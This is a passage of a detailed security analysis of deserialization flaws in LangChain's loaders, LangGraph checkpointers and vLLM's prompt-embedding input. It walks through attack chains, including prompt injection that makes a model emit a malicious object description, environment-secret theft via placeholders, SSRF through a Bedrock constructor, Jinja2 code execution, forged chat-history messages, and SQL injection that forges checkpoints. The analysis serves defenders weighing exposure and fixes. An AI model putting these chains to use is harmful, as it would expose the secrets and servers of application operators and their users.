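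The older streaming code also shows details that the advisory omits. Version 1 of `astream_events()` loads a step's inputs when the step starts and again when it ends, so a harmful constructor could run before the step's own code could check anything. `astream_log()` doesn't report inputs and loads only outputs. Both load only the records of steps inside the outermost run, not the record of that run itself, and skip any step the developer has filtered out. An application that streams a single bare model call would have no inner step to load.

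According to the advisory, an application is exposed only if all four of these are true:

1. It accepts untrusted structured input, such as JSON, from a user or a network request.
2. It doesn't validate that input, or reduce it to a harmless fixed form, before calling LangChain.
3. The attacker's nested dictionaries or lists survive in the inputs or outputs of a run.
4. It uses an affected interface that later deserializes the run.

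These cover the first three links of the chain above and assume the rest. They also explain why the advisory says an application that turns each request into a plain string before calling LangChain is unlikely to be exposed. That reasoning is convincing for data that arrives in requests.

An application that accepts only plain text from its users may still call a tool that returns JSON written by a stranger. The tool's result is the output of a run, and the streaming code loads outputs as well as inputs. If the framework has already wrapped the result in a message object, `load()` skips it, because the function only goes through dictionaries and lists. If the result is still a bare dictionary, `load()` goes through it. A team checking its application should therefore count whatever its tools fetch as "untrusted structured input", though the wording of the first condition suggests something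 narrower.

The vulnerability affects langchain-core versions before 0.3.85 and versions 1.0.0 to 1.3.2, and is fixed in 0.3.85 and 1.3.3. The release notes for 1.3.3, which SemanticDiff reproduces, describe the main change as hardening `load()` "against untrusted manifests" (a manifest is a saved object description). The same release closed the loophole for secret placeholders. The entry in the US government's vulnerability database, NVD's *CVE-2026-44843 Detail* (2026), dates from May 26, so a team that relied on that database alone would have heard of the problem eighteen days late. NVD had not yet made its own severity assessment at that point.

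LangChain also deprecated the three interfaces but did not remove them. They had not been marked as outdated before, although the documentation already mostly recommended newer ways of streaming and keeping history. LangChain's *history* reference page now labels `RunnableWithMessageHistory` as deprecated. The JavaScript library followed in version 1.1.45 of @langchain/core, whose changelog lists the deprecation of `streamLog`, version 1 of `streamEvents` and the JavaScript class for message history. Since the Python advisory doesn't specify which objects the old interfaces can still build after the upgrade, moving to the newer interfaces is safer than upgrading alone.

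The advisory credits one GitHub account with the original report and four others with similar findings. The December advisory had named the functions, so this second flaw was probably not hard to find. It also bears out Porat's December warning that a quick review of the code might not catch every variant.

### Whether one prompt is enough

Porat also wrote that an exploit "can be triggered by a single text prompt". This referred to the December flaw, where the model's own output could carry the attack. Prompt injection can cause this, according to the December advisory. The May advisory lists four conditions and refers to structured input, so the flaw it describes seems much harder to reach. This is partly because the May conditions concern a different case, applications that pass a client's JSON to LangChain.

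Even for the December flaw, though, the statement holds only for some applications. One prompt can start the process, but the model then has to write the description accurately, a parser has to turn it into a dictionary, the dictionary has to land in a free-form field, and the application has to save and reload that field through one of the affected paths. The attacker controls only the prompt, and apart from the model's compliance, the developer settled the rest when building the application. Cyata's post doesn't demonstrate the whole sequence. Porat withheld a working exploit to give security teams time, so the post has no case in which typed text became a dictionary in `additional_kwargs`. The advisory's demonstration doesn't supply one either, since it starts from a dictionary already inside the program.

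Both advisories rate the attack as low in complexity and as needing no account and no action by a victim. But under CVSS, the scoring system, assessors are supposed to assume that the software is set up in the vulnerable way. A score of 9.3 therefore describes the severity for an application that meets the conditions, and is little evidence of how many do. Porat's sentence is best read to mean that a chat user, or someone who writes a web page that the assistant reads, may be able to carry out the attack with no other access. This doesn't mean that every chat box that uses LangChain is vulnerable.

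Gurple's catalogue proposes an experiment on the question but reports no results and describes the example code as "coming soon". A script sends a prompt to a deliberately vulnerable application in a container. The application passes the prompt to gpt-oss:20b, an open-weight OpenAI model running on the tester's machine, and gives the model's output to LangChain's loader. The prompt asks the model to output a particular JSON object, a placeholder for an environment variable called `FLAG`. The test succeeds if the value of `FLAG` appears in the container's output.

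If someone ran the experiment, it could show that a fairly small model will reproduce an object description on request, and how often, over many attempts, it does so accurately enough to parse. The rate matters because models add introductions and formatting that would make a strict parser fail. Using a flag is also sensible because, as Gurple warns, models often invent realistic-looking secrets, and a model is very unlikely to guess an arbitrary string it has never seen.

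The experiment could not show that ordinary applications are vulnerable, because its design assumes the disputed steps. A model's reply normally arrives as the text of a message, and LangChain would save and reload that text as a string. Gurple's application deliberately sends it to the loader. The test is also weak evidence on whether the secret would reach an attacker, since it looks for the flag in the container's own output, which an outsider normally can't read. And it covers only a direct request from the user. A test of indirect prompt injection would have to place the instruction in a document that the model reads while doing something else. A more informative experiment would take an unmodified application that uses one of the twelve paths, give the attacker only the chat box or a web page, and count how often reloading produces an object.

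Gurple's routes through a camera (a QR code or a t-shirt) or a voice assistant have even less evidence, only a one-sentence note and no test. Both produce strings, and a speech recogniser would also have to transcribe every brace, colon and quotation mark correctly.

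## What a rebuilt object can do

Once an attacker's dictionary reaches a loader, the damage depends on what the loader will build from it. LangChain's allowlist rules out the arbitrary function calls that pickle permits, but it restricts only which classes the loader can build. The attacker still chooses the constructor's arguments for every permitted class.

Suppose the calendar can subscribe to shared calendars, and its developer adds a class `Feed` to the allowlist so that subscriptions survive a restart. The `Feed` constructor takes a web address and a password and immediately downloads the shared calendar. A user who can inject a `Feed` therefore decides which address the server contacts, even though the allowlist works as the developer intended. To prevent this, the developer would also have to check the address.

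### The packages LangChain trusted

Two accounts of LangChain's old allowlist differ on which packages it trusted. The December advisory, in OSV's copy, lists langchain_core, langchain and langchain_community. It states that an attacker could build any class in them that derives from `Serializable`, LangChain's base class for objects it can save. Porat's post for Cyata also lists langchain_openai, langchain_aws and langchain_anthropic, which connect LangChain to particular companies' models. If the advisory's list were right, an attacker could not have built the most damaging class Porat found, because it belongs to langchain_aws.

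LangChain's source code from before the fix shows that Porat was right. The default list had fourteen packages, the three in the advisory and eleven more for particular model providers. For langchain and langchain_community, the loader built only classes that appeared in a fixed table of saved names. For the other twelve, it could also use the saved name as an import path and load the class from that module, provided that the class derived from `Serializable`. The advisory therefore left out eleven of the twelve packages that fit its description and included two that don't.

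The old loader was also less strict than the serializer. According to LangChain's reference pages, a class that derives from `Serializable` can't be saved until its developer opts in, a rule meant to prevent accidental saving. The loader never checked for this opt-in, so an attacker could build objects that LangChain would not have saved.

The attacker supplied only names, so the package had to be on the server already. Most permitted classes also had harmless constructors, so Porat had to search LangChain's partner packages for one that did something useful to an attacker.

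### Secrets from the server's environment

Servers often keep API keys and passwords in environment variables, which are named settings that a program receives when it starts. LangChain's placeholder for a secret contains the name of the secret to look up. In the old code, the loader looked for that name first among any secrets the developer had passed to it, then among the environment variables, and replaced the placeholder with the value it found. An attacker who injected a placeholder could therefore make the loader fetch any environment variable. The allowlist didn't prevent this, because a placeholder doesn't name a class and the code processed placeholders before checking any classes.

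The attack required the lookup to be switched on, and it was on by default until the fix. The attacker also had to know the variable's name, but this is rarely difficult because most developers use the names in their model provider's instructions. If the attacker guessed wrong, the loader returned an empty value instead of an error.

Getting the secret back to the attacker is harder, because the lookup leaves it in a rebuilt dictionary in the server's memory. In Porat's example, a message history becomes part of the model's context, the text the model reads before replying, so a user could ask the model to repeat the secret. This works only if the application sends the model the field that contains the secret, and an application may well send a message's text without its metadata.

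### Constructors that make network requests

Porat also found a way to get secrets out without seeing any reply. One class in langchain_aws, a chat model for Amazon's Bedrock service, makes a web request as soon as the loader constructs it. The address comes from a constructor argument, so an attacker can choose it. This is server-side request forgery (SSRF). Mason Daugherty, a LangChain maintainer, described the same behaviour in the discussion of Chin's *fix(core): add init validator and serialization mappings for Bedrock models* (2025), a proposed change to LangChain's code.

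The request also includes the value of another constructor argument, which the attacker can set to a placeholder for a secret. LangChain's loader processes the innermost dictionaries first, so it replaces the placeholder with the secret before calling the constructor, which then sends the secret as an ordinary string. In the calendar example, the attacker would supply a `Feed` with their own address and a placeholder for the mail server password in place of the shared calendar's password. The mail password would then appear in the attacker's web server log.

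This makes indirect prompt injection much more useful to an attacker. Someone who plants instructions in a web page usually can't see what the agent tells its user, but doesn't need to if the server sends the secret directly to them. According to Porat, the request could carry any environment variable, not just Amazon's keys. The attack required langchain_aws on the server, the environment lookup turned on, and a network that allowed connections to the attacker's address. Porat published no working exploit, but Daugherty's description supports the account of the request, and the old source code confirms the lookup and the order of loading.

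The request can be dangerous even without a placeholder. Daugherty warned that the request might expose AWS credentials on cloud servers that receive them through an assigned role.

Other model classes may send nothing when the loader constructs them but store an address for later requests. LangChain's reference warns that all of such a model's requests would then go to the attacker's host. This requires the application to use the rebuilt model, which is unlikely if the object is in a message's metadata but much more likely if a developer downloads a prompt together with its model. The LangSmith flaw from July 2026 worked this way, since OSV notes that a shared prompt can set the model's address and the headers sent with each request. The attacker's host would then receive the application's prompts and probably its API key. OSV's *CVE-2026-45134* lists the Python kit before version 0.8.0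 and the JavaScript and TypeScript kit before 0.6.0 as affected.

### Templates that run code

Jinja2 is a language for text templates, which have gaps that a program fills in later. Its templates can also contain expressions, and Porat writes that rendering a template (filling in the gaps) can run arbitrary Python code. LangChain's `PromptTemplate` class supports Jinja2, and the old loader permitted this class by default, so an attacker could inject a template that contained code.

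Porat found no way to run that code through `loads()` alone. The application also had to use the rebuilt template in a way that rendered it. Code written to handle a dictionary of metadata would not normally do this, but an application that loads a saved prompt normally renders it, so the danger is greatest where people share or store prompts.

Porat suspected that a more direct route existed and asked readers for ideas, but had not confirmed one. Porat also thought that `Chain`, a class that earlier versions permitted, might have provided a path to rendering. Red Hat, a software company that ships LangChain in some of its products, says on its vulnerability page that the flaw allows remote attackers to run arbitrary code, and does not mention rendering. Porat's narrower claim has better support, because Red Hat's own severity assessment assumes a low impact on data integrity and none on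 availability, while an attacker who can run arbitrary code can usually alter the application's data and shut it down.

### Forged messages

An attacker can also do harm with a class whose constructor does nothing dangerous. A chat model receives a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role. System messages contain the developer's instructions, human messages contain the user's words, and AI messages contain the model's earlier replies. LangChain has a class for each role, so an attacker who can inject a message object can choose its role as well as its text.

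OSV's advisory for CVE-2026-44843, the May 2026 flaw in the older streaming and history code, lists "persistent chat-history poisoning" among the realistic impacts. In this attack, a forged message stays in the history for later turns. A user can already type anything as a human message, but a forged system message looks like an instruction from the developer. A forged AI message can make it seem that the model has already agreed to a request or checked a fact.

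For this attack to work, the application has to store the rebuilt message, reload it and send it to the model, and the message has to influence the model. The advisory reports no experiment on how often such messages influence models, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Checking the object's type wouldn't prevent the attack, because the forged message is a real message object, which is what the history is meant to hold. The application would need to check where the message came from.

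### The defaults that changed in December 2025

The release that added escaping also changed three default settings of `load()` and `loads()`.

| New default | What it stops | What it breaks | If a developer turns it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| `secrets_from_env=False` | Placeholders that fetch environment variables | Saved models that get their API keys this way | A placeholder can again fetch any variable it names |
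| `allowed_objects="core"` | Objects from outside LangChain's core package, including the Bedrock model | Saved models from other providers, and developers' own classes | With `"all"`, attackers can build and configure other providers' models |
| `init_validator` rejects Jinja2 | Injected Jinja2 templates | Legitimate saved Jinja2 templates | An injected template can run code if the application renders it |

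None of these settings stops a forged message, because the message classes are in the core package.

The settings work best together. If a developer turns the environment lookup back on but keeps the core allowlist, a placeholder can fetch a secret, but the Bedrock class is unavailable to send it out, so the attacker needs the application to reveal it. If the developer permits all listed classes but leaves the lookup off, a constructor may still contact the attacker, but the loader won't fill in a secret from the environment.

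That second combination is still not entirely safe, because `secrets_from_env` controls only what the loader looks up, and a permitted class might read the environment directly. The May advisory mentions the possibility of an object that reads credentials or contacts an attacker's address during construction. Developers can also pass secrets to the loader in a table called `secrets_map`. A placeholder can fetch anything in this table even when the environment lookup is off, so LangChain recommends including only the secrets that the saved object requires.

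The new allowlist is more precise than the old one, which consisted mainly of package names. The loader now computes a set of permitted class paths, according to Supermodel Tools' *Reviver Class*, a copy of the repaired code. Even the `"all"` setting is narrower than the old default because it covers only classes in LangChain's table of saved names. Developers can also supply their own list of classes, which is safer still if the list is short.

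According to the advisory, the new default allowlist is limited to langchain_core. OpenAI and Anthropic models are in other packages, so an application that loads them needs to permit them explicitly. The advisory's migration guide is misleading on this point, because it says that code using standard types, including those models, will work unchanged.

An earlier version of LangChain's reference described the default list, `"core"`, as safe for simple types such as messages and documents, whose constructors have no side effects. The newer version keeps `"core"` as the default but calls it unsafe for saved objects from untrusted sources. It doesn't identify a core class with a harmful constructor, so the change may be a precaution rather than a response to a particular gadget. For untrusted input that a developer must load, it recommends either a short explicit list or a new setting, `"messages"`,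 which permits only chat messages.

LangChain calls `"messages"` safe for untrusted input. This is reasonable as far as constructors are concerned, since building a message shouldn't run commands or contact another server. But the setting permits the objects an attacker needs to poison a chat history, including the forged AI message in the May advisory.

The template check is a function that receives a class's name and constructor arguments before the loader builds the object, and can block it by raising an error. LangChain's *default_init_validator* describes the standard version, which rejects Jinja2 templates. The core allowlist alone wouldn't stop them, because it includes prompt templates. The December advisory suggests that developers who need to load a legitimate Jinja2 template permit only `PromptTemplate` and pass `init_validator=None`, but warns them to do this only with data they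 trust.

A developer can also disable the Jinja2 check by accident. LangChain uses its default validator, which contains the check, only if the developer doesn't provide another one. Someone who writes a validator to restrict web addresses, for example, therefore has to include the Jinja2 check as well, or injected templates will get through.

### The return of the Bedrock class

The new allowlist soon caused errors for legitimate Bedrock users. Seshadri (2026), in *fix(core): add ChatBedrockConverse to deserialization allowlist*, described an error that appeared with version 1.2.5 when developers downloaded a saved prompt along with its Bedrock model. LangChain's table lacked the ChatBedrockConverse class, and Seshadri proposed adding a single entry for it.

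This was the class Porat had used to send secrets out. The proposal asked reviewers to check the entry's spelling carefully and promised no change for any other class, but didn't mention the request that the constructor makes. A maintainer closed it because it duplicated Chin's earlier proposal. Allowlists can easily grow this way, since each addition fixes a real problem for someone and the risk may be in a constructor that the reviewer never reads.

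Chin had proposed a similar addition on December 27, 2025, days after the advisory. Daugherty pointed out that it would let attackers make the server send requests, and suggested a validator. Chin added one that refused to load any Bedrock model whose saved description contained a custom address. It covered six class names, because some other Bedrock classes appeared to have the same weakness. Passing `init_validator=None` did not turn the validator off. Chin also moved the validators ahead of the step that imports a class's module, since importing a Python module runs code in it. LangChain merged the change on April 3, 2026, and version 1.2.26 followed.

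LangChain's earlier page, *validators*, described these checks as a defence against problems such as SSRF. But the release notes in Tech Dashboard's *langchain-core 1.4.1 リリース* list the removal of "Bedrock prevalidation from load". According to LangChain's newer reference, loading restores any custom address in the saved description, and the resulting requests are "expected behavior". LangChain advises developers to load only descriptions they trust, or to permit only classes that don't take an address.

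This policy has some justification, because a company may have good reasons to send its model requests through its own address, and a loader that rejects such settings can't restore the company's saved models. The special check for Bedrock also didn't cover other providers' classes. But it had blocked a known gadget even when a developer chose a broad allowlist. Without it, an application on version 1.4.1 or later that loads an attacker's object description with `"all"` can again build a Bedrock model that uses the attacker's address. The default, `"core"`, still excludes the class.

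## Saved agent state as a carrier

LangChain's loader builds only classes on a list, even at its loosest setting. LangGraph, the same company's framework for multi-step agents, saves their progress with a different serializer. In at least two of that serializer's formats, saved data could name any Python function on the server, and the loader would call it. Porat (2026), in *From SQLi to RCE*, reports that LangGraph is downloaded more than 50 million times a month.

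### What a checkpointer saves

A LangGraph agent consists of nodes, which are steps such as calling the model or running a tool. The nodes share a state, a set of named values that each node can read and change. According to LangChain's developer guide *Checkpointers*, a component called a checkpointer saves this state as a checkpoint each time the agent finishes a step. It stores each checkpoint under a thread, an identifier for a series of runs such as one conversation. An agent with two nodes in a row produces four checkpoints: an empty one, one with the user's input, and one after each node.

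The user's input goes into the database before or while the first node runs, unless the developer has chosen to save only at the end of a run. A node that checks the input for suspicious content therefore can't be relied on to keep it out of the database.

LangGraph loads a checkpoint when the user sends another message in the same thread, a person approves an action that the agent had paused on, the agent restarts after a crash, or a developer replays an old run. An application can also call `get_state_history()`, which loads every checkpoint that matches a search. By default, each checkpoint contains the full state, so a dictionary that an attacker got into the state will stay in new checkpoints until a node replaces it.

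As with LangChain's document stores, the injected data stays in storage and takes effect only in a later call, when the loader builds the object. That call might come when a support worker opens the conversation's history. The call's own input would look harmless in the logs, so an investigator would have to search the stored state.

LangGraph's default serializer, `JsonPlusSerializer`, stores each value as encoded bytes with a label that names their format. The formats include JSON, pickle and msgpack, a compact binary format similar to JSON. In the loading code that Porat reproduces, the label alone determines which decoder runs, except that pickle also requires a setting that is off by default for checkpoints. A program that has stopped writing a format may therefore still read it, and anyone who can alter a stored record can also change its label.

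Researchers reported six flaws in this machinery that became public between November 2025 and June 2026. All versions before the fixed one are vulnerable.

| Flaw | Where it is | What the attacker must control | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-64439 | JSON mode | A dictionary in the saved state, in a state that also contains invalid text | langgraph-checkpoint 3.0.0 |
| CVE-2025-67644 | History search, SQLite | Field names in a search filter | langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite 3.0.1 |
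| CVE-2026-27022 | History search, Redis (JavaScript) | Field names or values in a search filter | @langchain/langgraph-checkpoint-redis 1.0.2 |
| CVE-2026-27794 | Cache | Entries in the cache | langgraph-checkpoint 4.0.0 |
| CVE-2026-28277 | Msgpack mode | The bytes of a checkpoint | langgraph 1.0.10, but only with strict mode on |
| CVE-2026-48775 | JSON mode | The bytes of a checkpoint | langgraph-checkpoint 4.1.1 |

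### The fallback to JSON

Msgpack stores a Python object under a separate record type with a numeric code, so a dictionary cannot be mistaken for an object, whatever its keys. JSON has no such types, so LangGraph's JSON mode marked objects with a special key, a variant of LangChain's `lc`. A user's dictionary could include the same key and be mistaken for an object.

LangGraph normally used msgpack. But OSV's *GHSA-wwqv-p2pp-99h5* (2025), the maintainers' advisory for CVE-2025-64439, explains that versions of langgraph-checkpoint before 3.0 switched to JSON if the msgpack encoder failed on an invalid Unicode character. Such characters are surrogates, codes that have meaning only in pairs. A Python string can contain half a pair, for example if another program cut an emoji in two, but UTF-8, the standard text encoding, cannot represent it.

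The advisory's demonstration uses a state with a text field and a dictionary field. The first call supplies a dictionary that imitates an object description. A node then returns text containing half a surrogate pair, simulating fetched text. The msgpack encoder fails, so LangGraph saves the whole state as JSON, including the dictionary, even though only the text caused the failure. The second call sends an ordinary greeting in the same thread. This loads the checkpoint, and the loader imports the module named in the dictionary and runs a command.

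The dictionary and the broken character can come from different places, such as a web request and a page that the agent reads. The attacker needs a free-form field in the state, as in the LangChain attacks, but doesn't need database access because the application saves the data itself.

A shorter version of the demonstration, printed just after the full one, leaves out the broken character. It shouldn't work as printed, because msgpack would accept the dictionary and return it as a dictionary.

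The developers presumably added the fallback so that one bad character wouldn't stop an agent. Their mistake was to let the data determine which format was used, when the formats had different guarantees. Such a serializer is only as safe as its weakest format, since an attacker can try to make the stronger one fail. The calendar would have the same flaw if it used the repaired `dump`, with escaping, but went back to the ten-line version whenever a note contained an unusual character. LangGraph could have raised an error instead, or replaced the character and tried msgpack again.

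Version 3.0.0 stopped the loader from rebuilding custom objects from JSON unless the developer had listed the exact module and class. The security company Miggo notes that this allowlist is empty by default and that the patch also removed the automatic fallback. Removing the fallback alone would not have been enough, because it affects only new checkpoints. An attacker's dictionary might already have been in the database as JSON, to be loaded when someone continued the conversation.

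The fix broke some legitimate uses. In a question on LangChain's forum, *JsonPlusSerializer does not serialize exceptions*, aecote92 reported having to rewrite classes after the upgrade and finding no way to restore saved exceptions, the objects Python uses to report errors. A reply sensibly suggested saving a plain description of the error instead, but it also sketched a function for turning the description back into an exception. The function imports the module named in the saved data, looks up the saved name and calls the result with the saved arguments, which is the operation the patch had just restricted. Anyone who copied the function would have that operation in their own code, and upgrading LangGraph would not remove it.

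### Functions named in msgpack

An attacker who controls the bytes can directly write msgpack's special record types, which a dictionary can't imitate. Porat shows how LangGraph handled one of these types. The record named a module and an item in that module, and included an argument. The loader imported the module and called the item with the argument.

The item was supposed to be a class, but the loader did not check. Python calls classes and functions in the same way, so a record could name a standard function that runs commands. LangGraph had left pickle off by default for checkpoints, but its preferred format gave an attacker much the same power. The code also suppressed errors and returned an empty value, so a failed attempt might leave little trace.

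GCVE's *GHSA-G48C-2WQR-H844* (2026), a copy of the maintainers' advisory for CVE-2026-28277, gives the flaw a severity of 6.8 out of 10. To exploit it, an attacker must be able to change saved checkpoints, for instance with stolen database credentials. The advisory lists langgraph 1.0.10 as the fixed version, while Porat's timeline lists version 4.0.1 of langgraph-checkpoint, the package that contains the serializer, so both are worth checking.

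Upgrading is not enough. The new versions have a strict mode that restricts msgpack to a built-in set of safe types, such as dates and identifiers, plus any types the developer lists, but this mode is optional. Without it, according to LangChain, the loader logs a warning about an unregistered type and builds the object anyway. On its page for *langgraph-checkpoint 4.3.2* (2026), released on November 14, LangChain still describes a default that "allows any Python type found in checkpoint data" and tells developers of new applications to set `LANGGRAPH_STRICT_MSGPACK=true` or supply their own list. A scanner that compares version numbers will report the flaw as fixed on a server where the loader can still call any function.

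According to the warning, a future version will block such types. In *How to register type in langgraph*, a poster named sog quoted the warning and asked how to make it go away. The poster had tried setting an environment variable that LangGraph doesn't read.

The default has probably stayed the same for compatibility. Under strict mode, objects of unlisted types come back as plain dictionaries, and code that expects the original object may fail. *[Feature Request] Wire allowed_msgpack_modules in langgraph.json* describes this problem for the automation company UiPath, whose library adds a few of its own types to customers' checkpoints. Listing those types turns on strict mode for everything, so the customers' own types also come back as dictionaries.

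LangGraph can avoid much of this by building an allowlist from the types a developer has declared for the agent's state, but only in strict mode and only if the checkpointer accepts the list. Several companies make checkpointers, and not all have kept up with the serializer's settings. MongoDB's *[LangGraph] Upgrade API used for serialization to allow input of allowed_json_modules* records that the company's checkpointer once gave developers no way to set the equivalent list for JSON. MongoDB has since marked the work as done.

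### Pickle in the cache

LangGraph can also cache a node's result so the agent doesn't have to rerun the node on the same input. The cache used the same serializer as the checkpointer, but with the pickle setting turned on. If msgpack couldn't encode a result, the cache stored it as a pickle, as OSV's *GHSA-mhr3-j7m5-c7c9* (2026) describes.

The pickle fallback resembles the JSON fallback but is harder to attack. Pickling an ordinary dictionary and loading it again returns the same dictionary, even if its keys resemble a marker, so an attacker who only supplies data to the application gains nothing by making msgpack fail. The attacker has to write to the cache directly, and can then label an entry as a pickle without causing a failure. The loader accepts pickles because of the fallback.

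Caching is off by default, and the developer also has to enable it for individual nodes. The advisory's examples of caches that an attacker might be able to write to include a Redis server (a database often used for caching) with weak or no authentication and a cache file with loose permissions. The advisory rates the flaw 6.6.

Version 4.0.0 of langgraph-checkpoint turned off the pickle setting. On its own, this probably would not have stopped an attacker who could write to the cache. The msgpack loader in that version could still call any function, so the attacker would only have needed to change the label.

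### A checkpoint that was never saved

The msgpack flaw appeared to require write access to the checkpoint store. In June 2026, Porat, who had found the LangChain flaw while at Cyata, published a way around this requirement with the security company Check Point.

It began with the search function behind `get_state_history()`. A developer can pass this function a filter, such as checkpoints whose `step` is 3. The checkpointer for SQLite, a small database that keeps its data in a file, turned the filter into a query in the database language SQL. It safely passed the value, 3, separately from the query, but it pasted the field name, `step`, straight into the query's text. OSV's *GHSA-9rwj-6rc7-p77c* (2025), the advisory for this flaw (CVE-2025-67644), confirms that the code did not validate field names. The missing-escape problem therefore recurred in SQL, because a name that contained a quotation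 mark could end the quoted part early, and the database would treat the rest as SQL.

An SQL query can return a row that is in no table, because its author can write the row's contents into the query. Porat used the injected text to add one such row to the search results, with a format label and bytes of the attacker's choice. The checkpointer could not distinguish this row from a saved checkpoint, so it decoded the bytes as msgpack, and the loader called the function named in them. The attacker could run commands on the server without changing the database.

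The chain worked only against applications whose developers ran LangGraph on their own server with the SQLite checkpointer, let users search the checkpoint history, and let them choose the field names in the filter. An application that let users supply only the filter values, or checked the field names against a fixed list, was not exposed. Customers of LangSmith Deployment, LangChain's hosted service, were not exposed either, because it uses PostgreSQL and doesn't allow custom checkpointers. LangGraph's download figures are therefore a poor guide to how many applications were at risk, especially as LangChain recommends SQLite for experiments and local work and PostgreSQL for production.

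The published route to running commands goes through SQLite alone, although Check Point, in a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2026), describes the chain as exploitable with "the SQLite or Redis checkpointer". The Redis flaw, CVE-2026-27022, involves the same kind of search filter, but GitLab's *CVE-2026-27022* (2026) places it in LangGraph's JavaScript package and rates its effect on confidentiality as high and on integrity and availability as none. Kodem's *CVE-2026-27022*, a copy of the fuller advisory, explains that an attacker could widen a search to include every thread and so read other users' conversations. That is serious for an application with many customers, but Porat describes no way to use the Redis flaw to forge a checkpoint, and the msgpack flaw is in the Python library.

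The Hacker News also gives 1.0.1 as the fixed version of the Redis package, where GitLab, Kodem and Porat all give 1.0.2.

### Is tampering only a problem after a break-in?

In their March advisory, as reproduced by GCVE, LangGraph's maintainers call the msgpack flaw a "post-exploitation / defense-in-depth issue". They argue that in most deployments, an attacker who can write to the checkpoint store has already broken in and caused a serious incident, which the flaw only makes worse. They reason the same way in their advisories on the cache and the later JSON flaw.

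A program has to trust some of its own storage, and an attacker who can rewrite an agent's saved state can already do a lot of damage, including inserting forged messages into its conversations. If only the agent can reach its database and its queries have no flaws, an attack would not begin at the msgpack loader.

But the chain shows that the argument's premise is wrong. The attacker needs to control the bytes that reach the loader, and write access to the store is only one way to do that. In this chain, a flaw in a query that only read the database was enough. CVE-2025-64439 is an even clearer exception, because the application itself saved the attacker's dictionary during normal operation.

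In the March advisory, LangGraph's developers also said they were "not aware of a practical exploitation path in existing deployments today". According to Porat, LangChain's team received reports of the SQLite and msgpack flaws on the same day, November 19, 2025. They fixed the SQLite flaw first, on December 10, and Porat credits them with breaking the attack chain quickly. So the statement may have been accurate for applications that had every update installed. But the advisory did not mention the SQLite flaw, and some teams had probably not installed its fix.

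Such a team had little reason to hurry. The December advisory in OSV rated the SQLite flaw 7.3, but as an attack that needs local access, with a low impact on data integrity and none on availability. That rating describes unauthorized reading of data, not a flaw that could help an attacker run commands. The advisory also suggested that users who can choose filter fields "likely already have legitimate access to query the checkpoint database". This is hard to accept because the advisory's own example of vulnerable code is a web endpoint that takes the field name from the user's request, and people who search their chat history on a website don't normally have access to the database behind it.

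A moderate score for the msgpack flaw by itself seems fair, but the maintainers' argument is a much weaker reason to leave the permissive default in place. It depends on every query, credential and administrative tool around the database being secure, and the maintainers note that running code inside the application can expose secrets and cloud credentials that the checkpoint store doesn't contain. Signing checkpoints would depend less on the rest of the system, because the loader could reject a forged checkpoint however it arrived.

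### Whether JSON mode can run code

The November 2025 advisory described code execution through JSON mode and included a working demonstration. Porat's June article, which came later, mentions JSON mode only to dismiss it as a format that "does not lead to code execution".

The dates mostly resolve the conflict. LangGraph had released the fix for JSON mode by the time its advisory appeared on November 5, two weeks before Porat's report. From version 3.0.0 on, the loader ignored LangGraph's own object descriptions unless a developer had listed the class, which left the reviver from LangChain's core package. Porat cites the earlier research on that reviver, which found no way to run code through it alone. The remark therefore fits version 3.0.0 and later with default settings but is wrong for older versions. The article doesn't name a version.

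It soon came into doubt even for the newer versions. On June 16, five days after the article, LangGraph's maintainers disclosed another flaw in JSON mode. OSV's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026) covers langgraph-checkpoint up to version 4.1.0 and warns that loading an altered JSON checkpoint could lead to code execution. The maintainers knew of no attacks and, as before, stressed that the attacker must first be able to change stored checkpoints.

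According to the fuller advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2573* (2026), the loader in version 4.1.1 rebuilds an object from JSON only by calling its class's ordinary constructor with the saved arguments. Earlier versions also accepted other methods, including one that skipped validation, so that the loader could restore an object whose class had changed since the save. LangGraph had not needed these methods for new checkpoints since it moved to msgpack. A minor drawback of removing them is that some checkpoints from before October 2025 now load as plain dictionaries.

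The advisory lists applications that use the default serializer as affected. LangChain's current reference gives an empty allowlist as the default for JSON, and the advisory doesn't explain how an altered checkpoint would get past one or include a demonstration. Applications that had added classes to the allowlist may have been most at risk. Until someone publishes the details, it is safest to assume that JSON mode could run code in every version before 4.1.1, from ordinary user data before 3.0.0 and from altered checkpoints after that.

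The CVE record describes the product as "LangGraph SQLite Checkpoint", but the affected package is langgraph-checkpoint, which applications also use with PostgreSQL and other databases. Applications that don't use SQLite therefore still need the update. Strict mode is not a substitute, because it restricts only msgpack, and an attacker who can forge a checkpoint can label it as JSON.

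## Serialized tensors and messages in model-serving engines

A serving engine, which runs the model, may deserialize data that a client has just sent, whereas LangGraph deserializes data that an application saved earlier. The engine may also unpickle messages from other processes in the same system, and some engines accept such messages from anyone who can connect.

### Why a client sends numbers instead of text

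A language model turns text into numbers before processing it. As vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* explains, the text first becomes token ids, which stand for words or parts of words. The model then looks up each id in a table it learned during training and gets a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers. These vectors are the prompt embeddings. vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine, lets a client skip these steps and send the vectors itself. According to AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron*, a client might do this because another system, such as an image encoder or a retrieval pipeline, has already produced them.

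Ten tokens with 4,096 numbers each make 40,960 numbers, which would be bulky as decimal digits in JSON. For vLLM, the client instead saves them with PyTorch (the machine-learning library vLLM is built on), encodes the resulting bytes as Base64, and puts them in the request under the key `prompt_embeds`, where a JSON parser reads them only as a long string.

That string contains a pickle as well as the numbers. PyTorch calls an array of numbers a tensor, and its function for saving tensors, `torch.save()`, uses pickle by default. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026) describes the result as a ZIP archive that holds a pickle and, in separate files, the numbers. vLLM therefore has to unpickle data from a client to read such a prompt.

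Other software, such as NVIDIA's Dynamo, passes these strings along. Dynamo distributes requests among engines. According to NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings*, its front end checks only the Base64 encoding and the size, and a worker process does the decoding. A faulty tensor with valid encoding and an acceptable size would pass both checks.

### An index outside the grid

On November 20, 2025, vLLM's maintainers published an advisory for CVE-2025-62164, which Omri Fainaro and Bary Levy of the AXION Security Research Team had found. CIRCL's *ghsa-mrw7-hf4f-83pf* (2025), a copy of the advisory, shows what the vulnerable code did with a prompt embedding:

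1. It decoded the Base64 string into bytes.
2. It passed the bytes to `torch.load()`, with a setting called `weights_only` that limits what a pickle can do.
3. It checked that the result was a tensor and that its numbers were in one of three floating-point formats.
4. It called `to_dense()`, which converts a sparse tensor into an ordinary, dense one.

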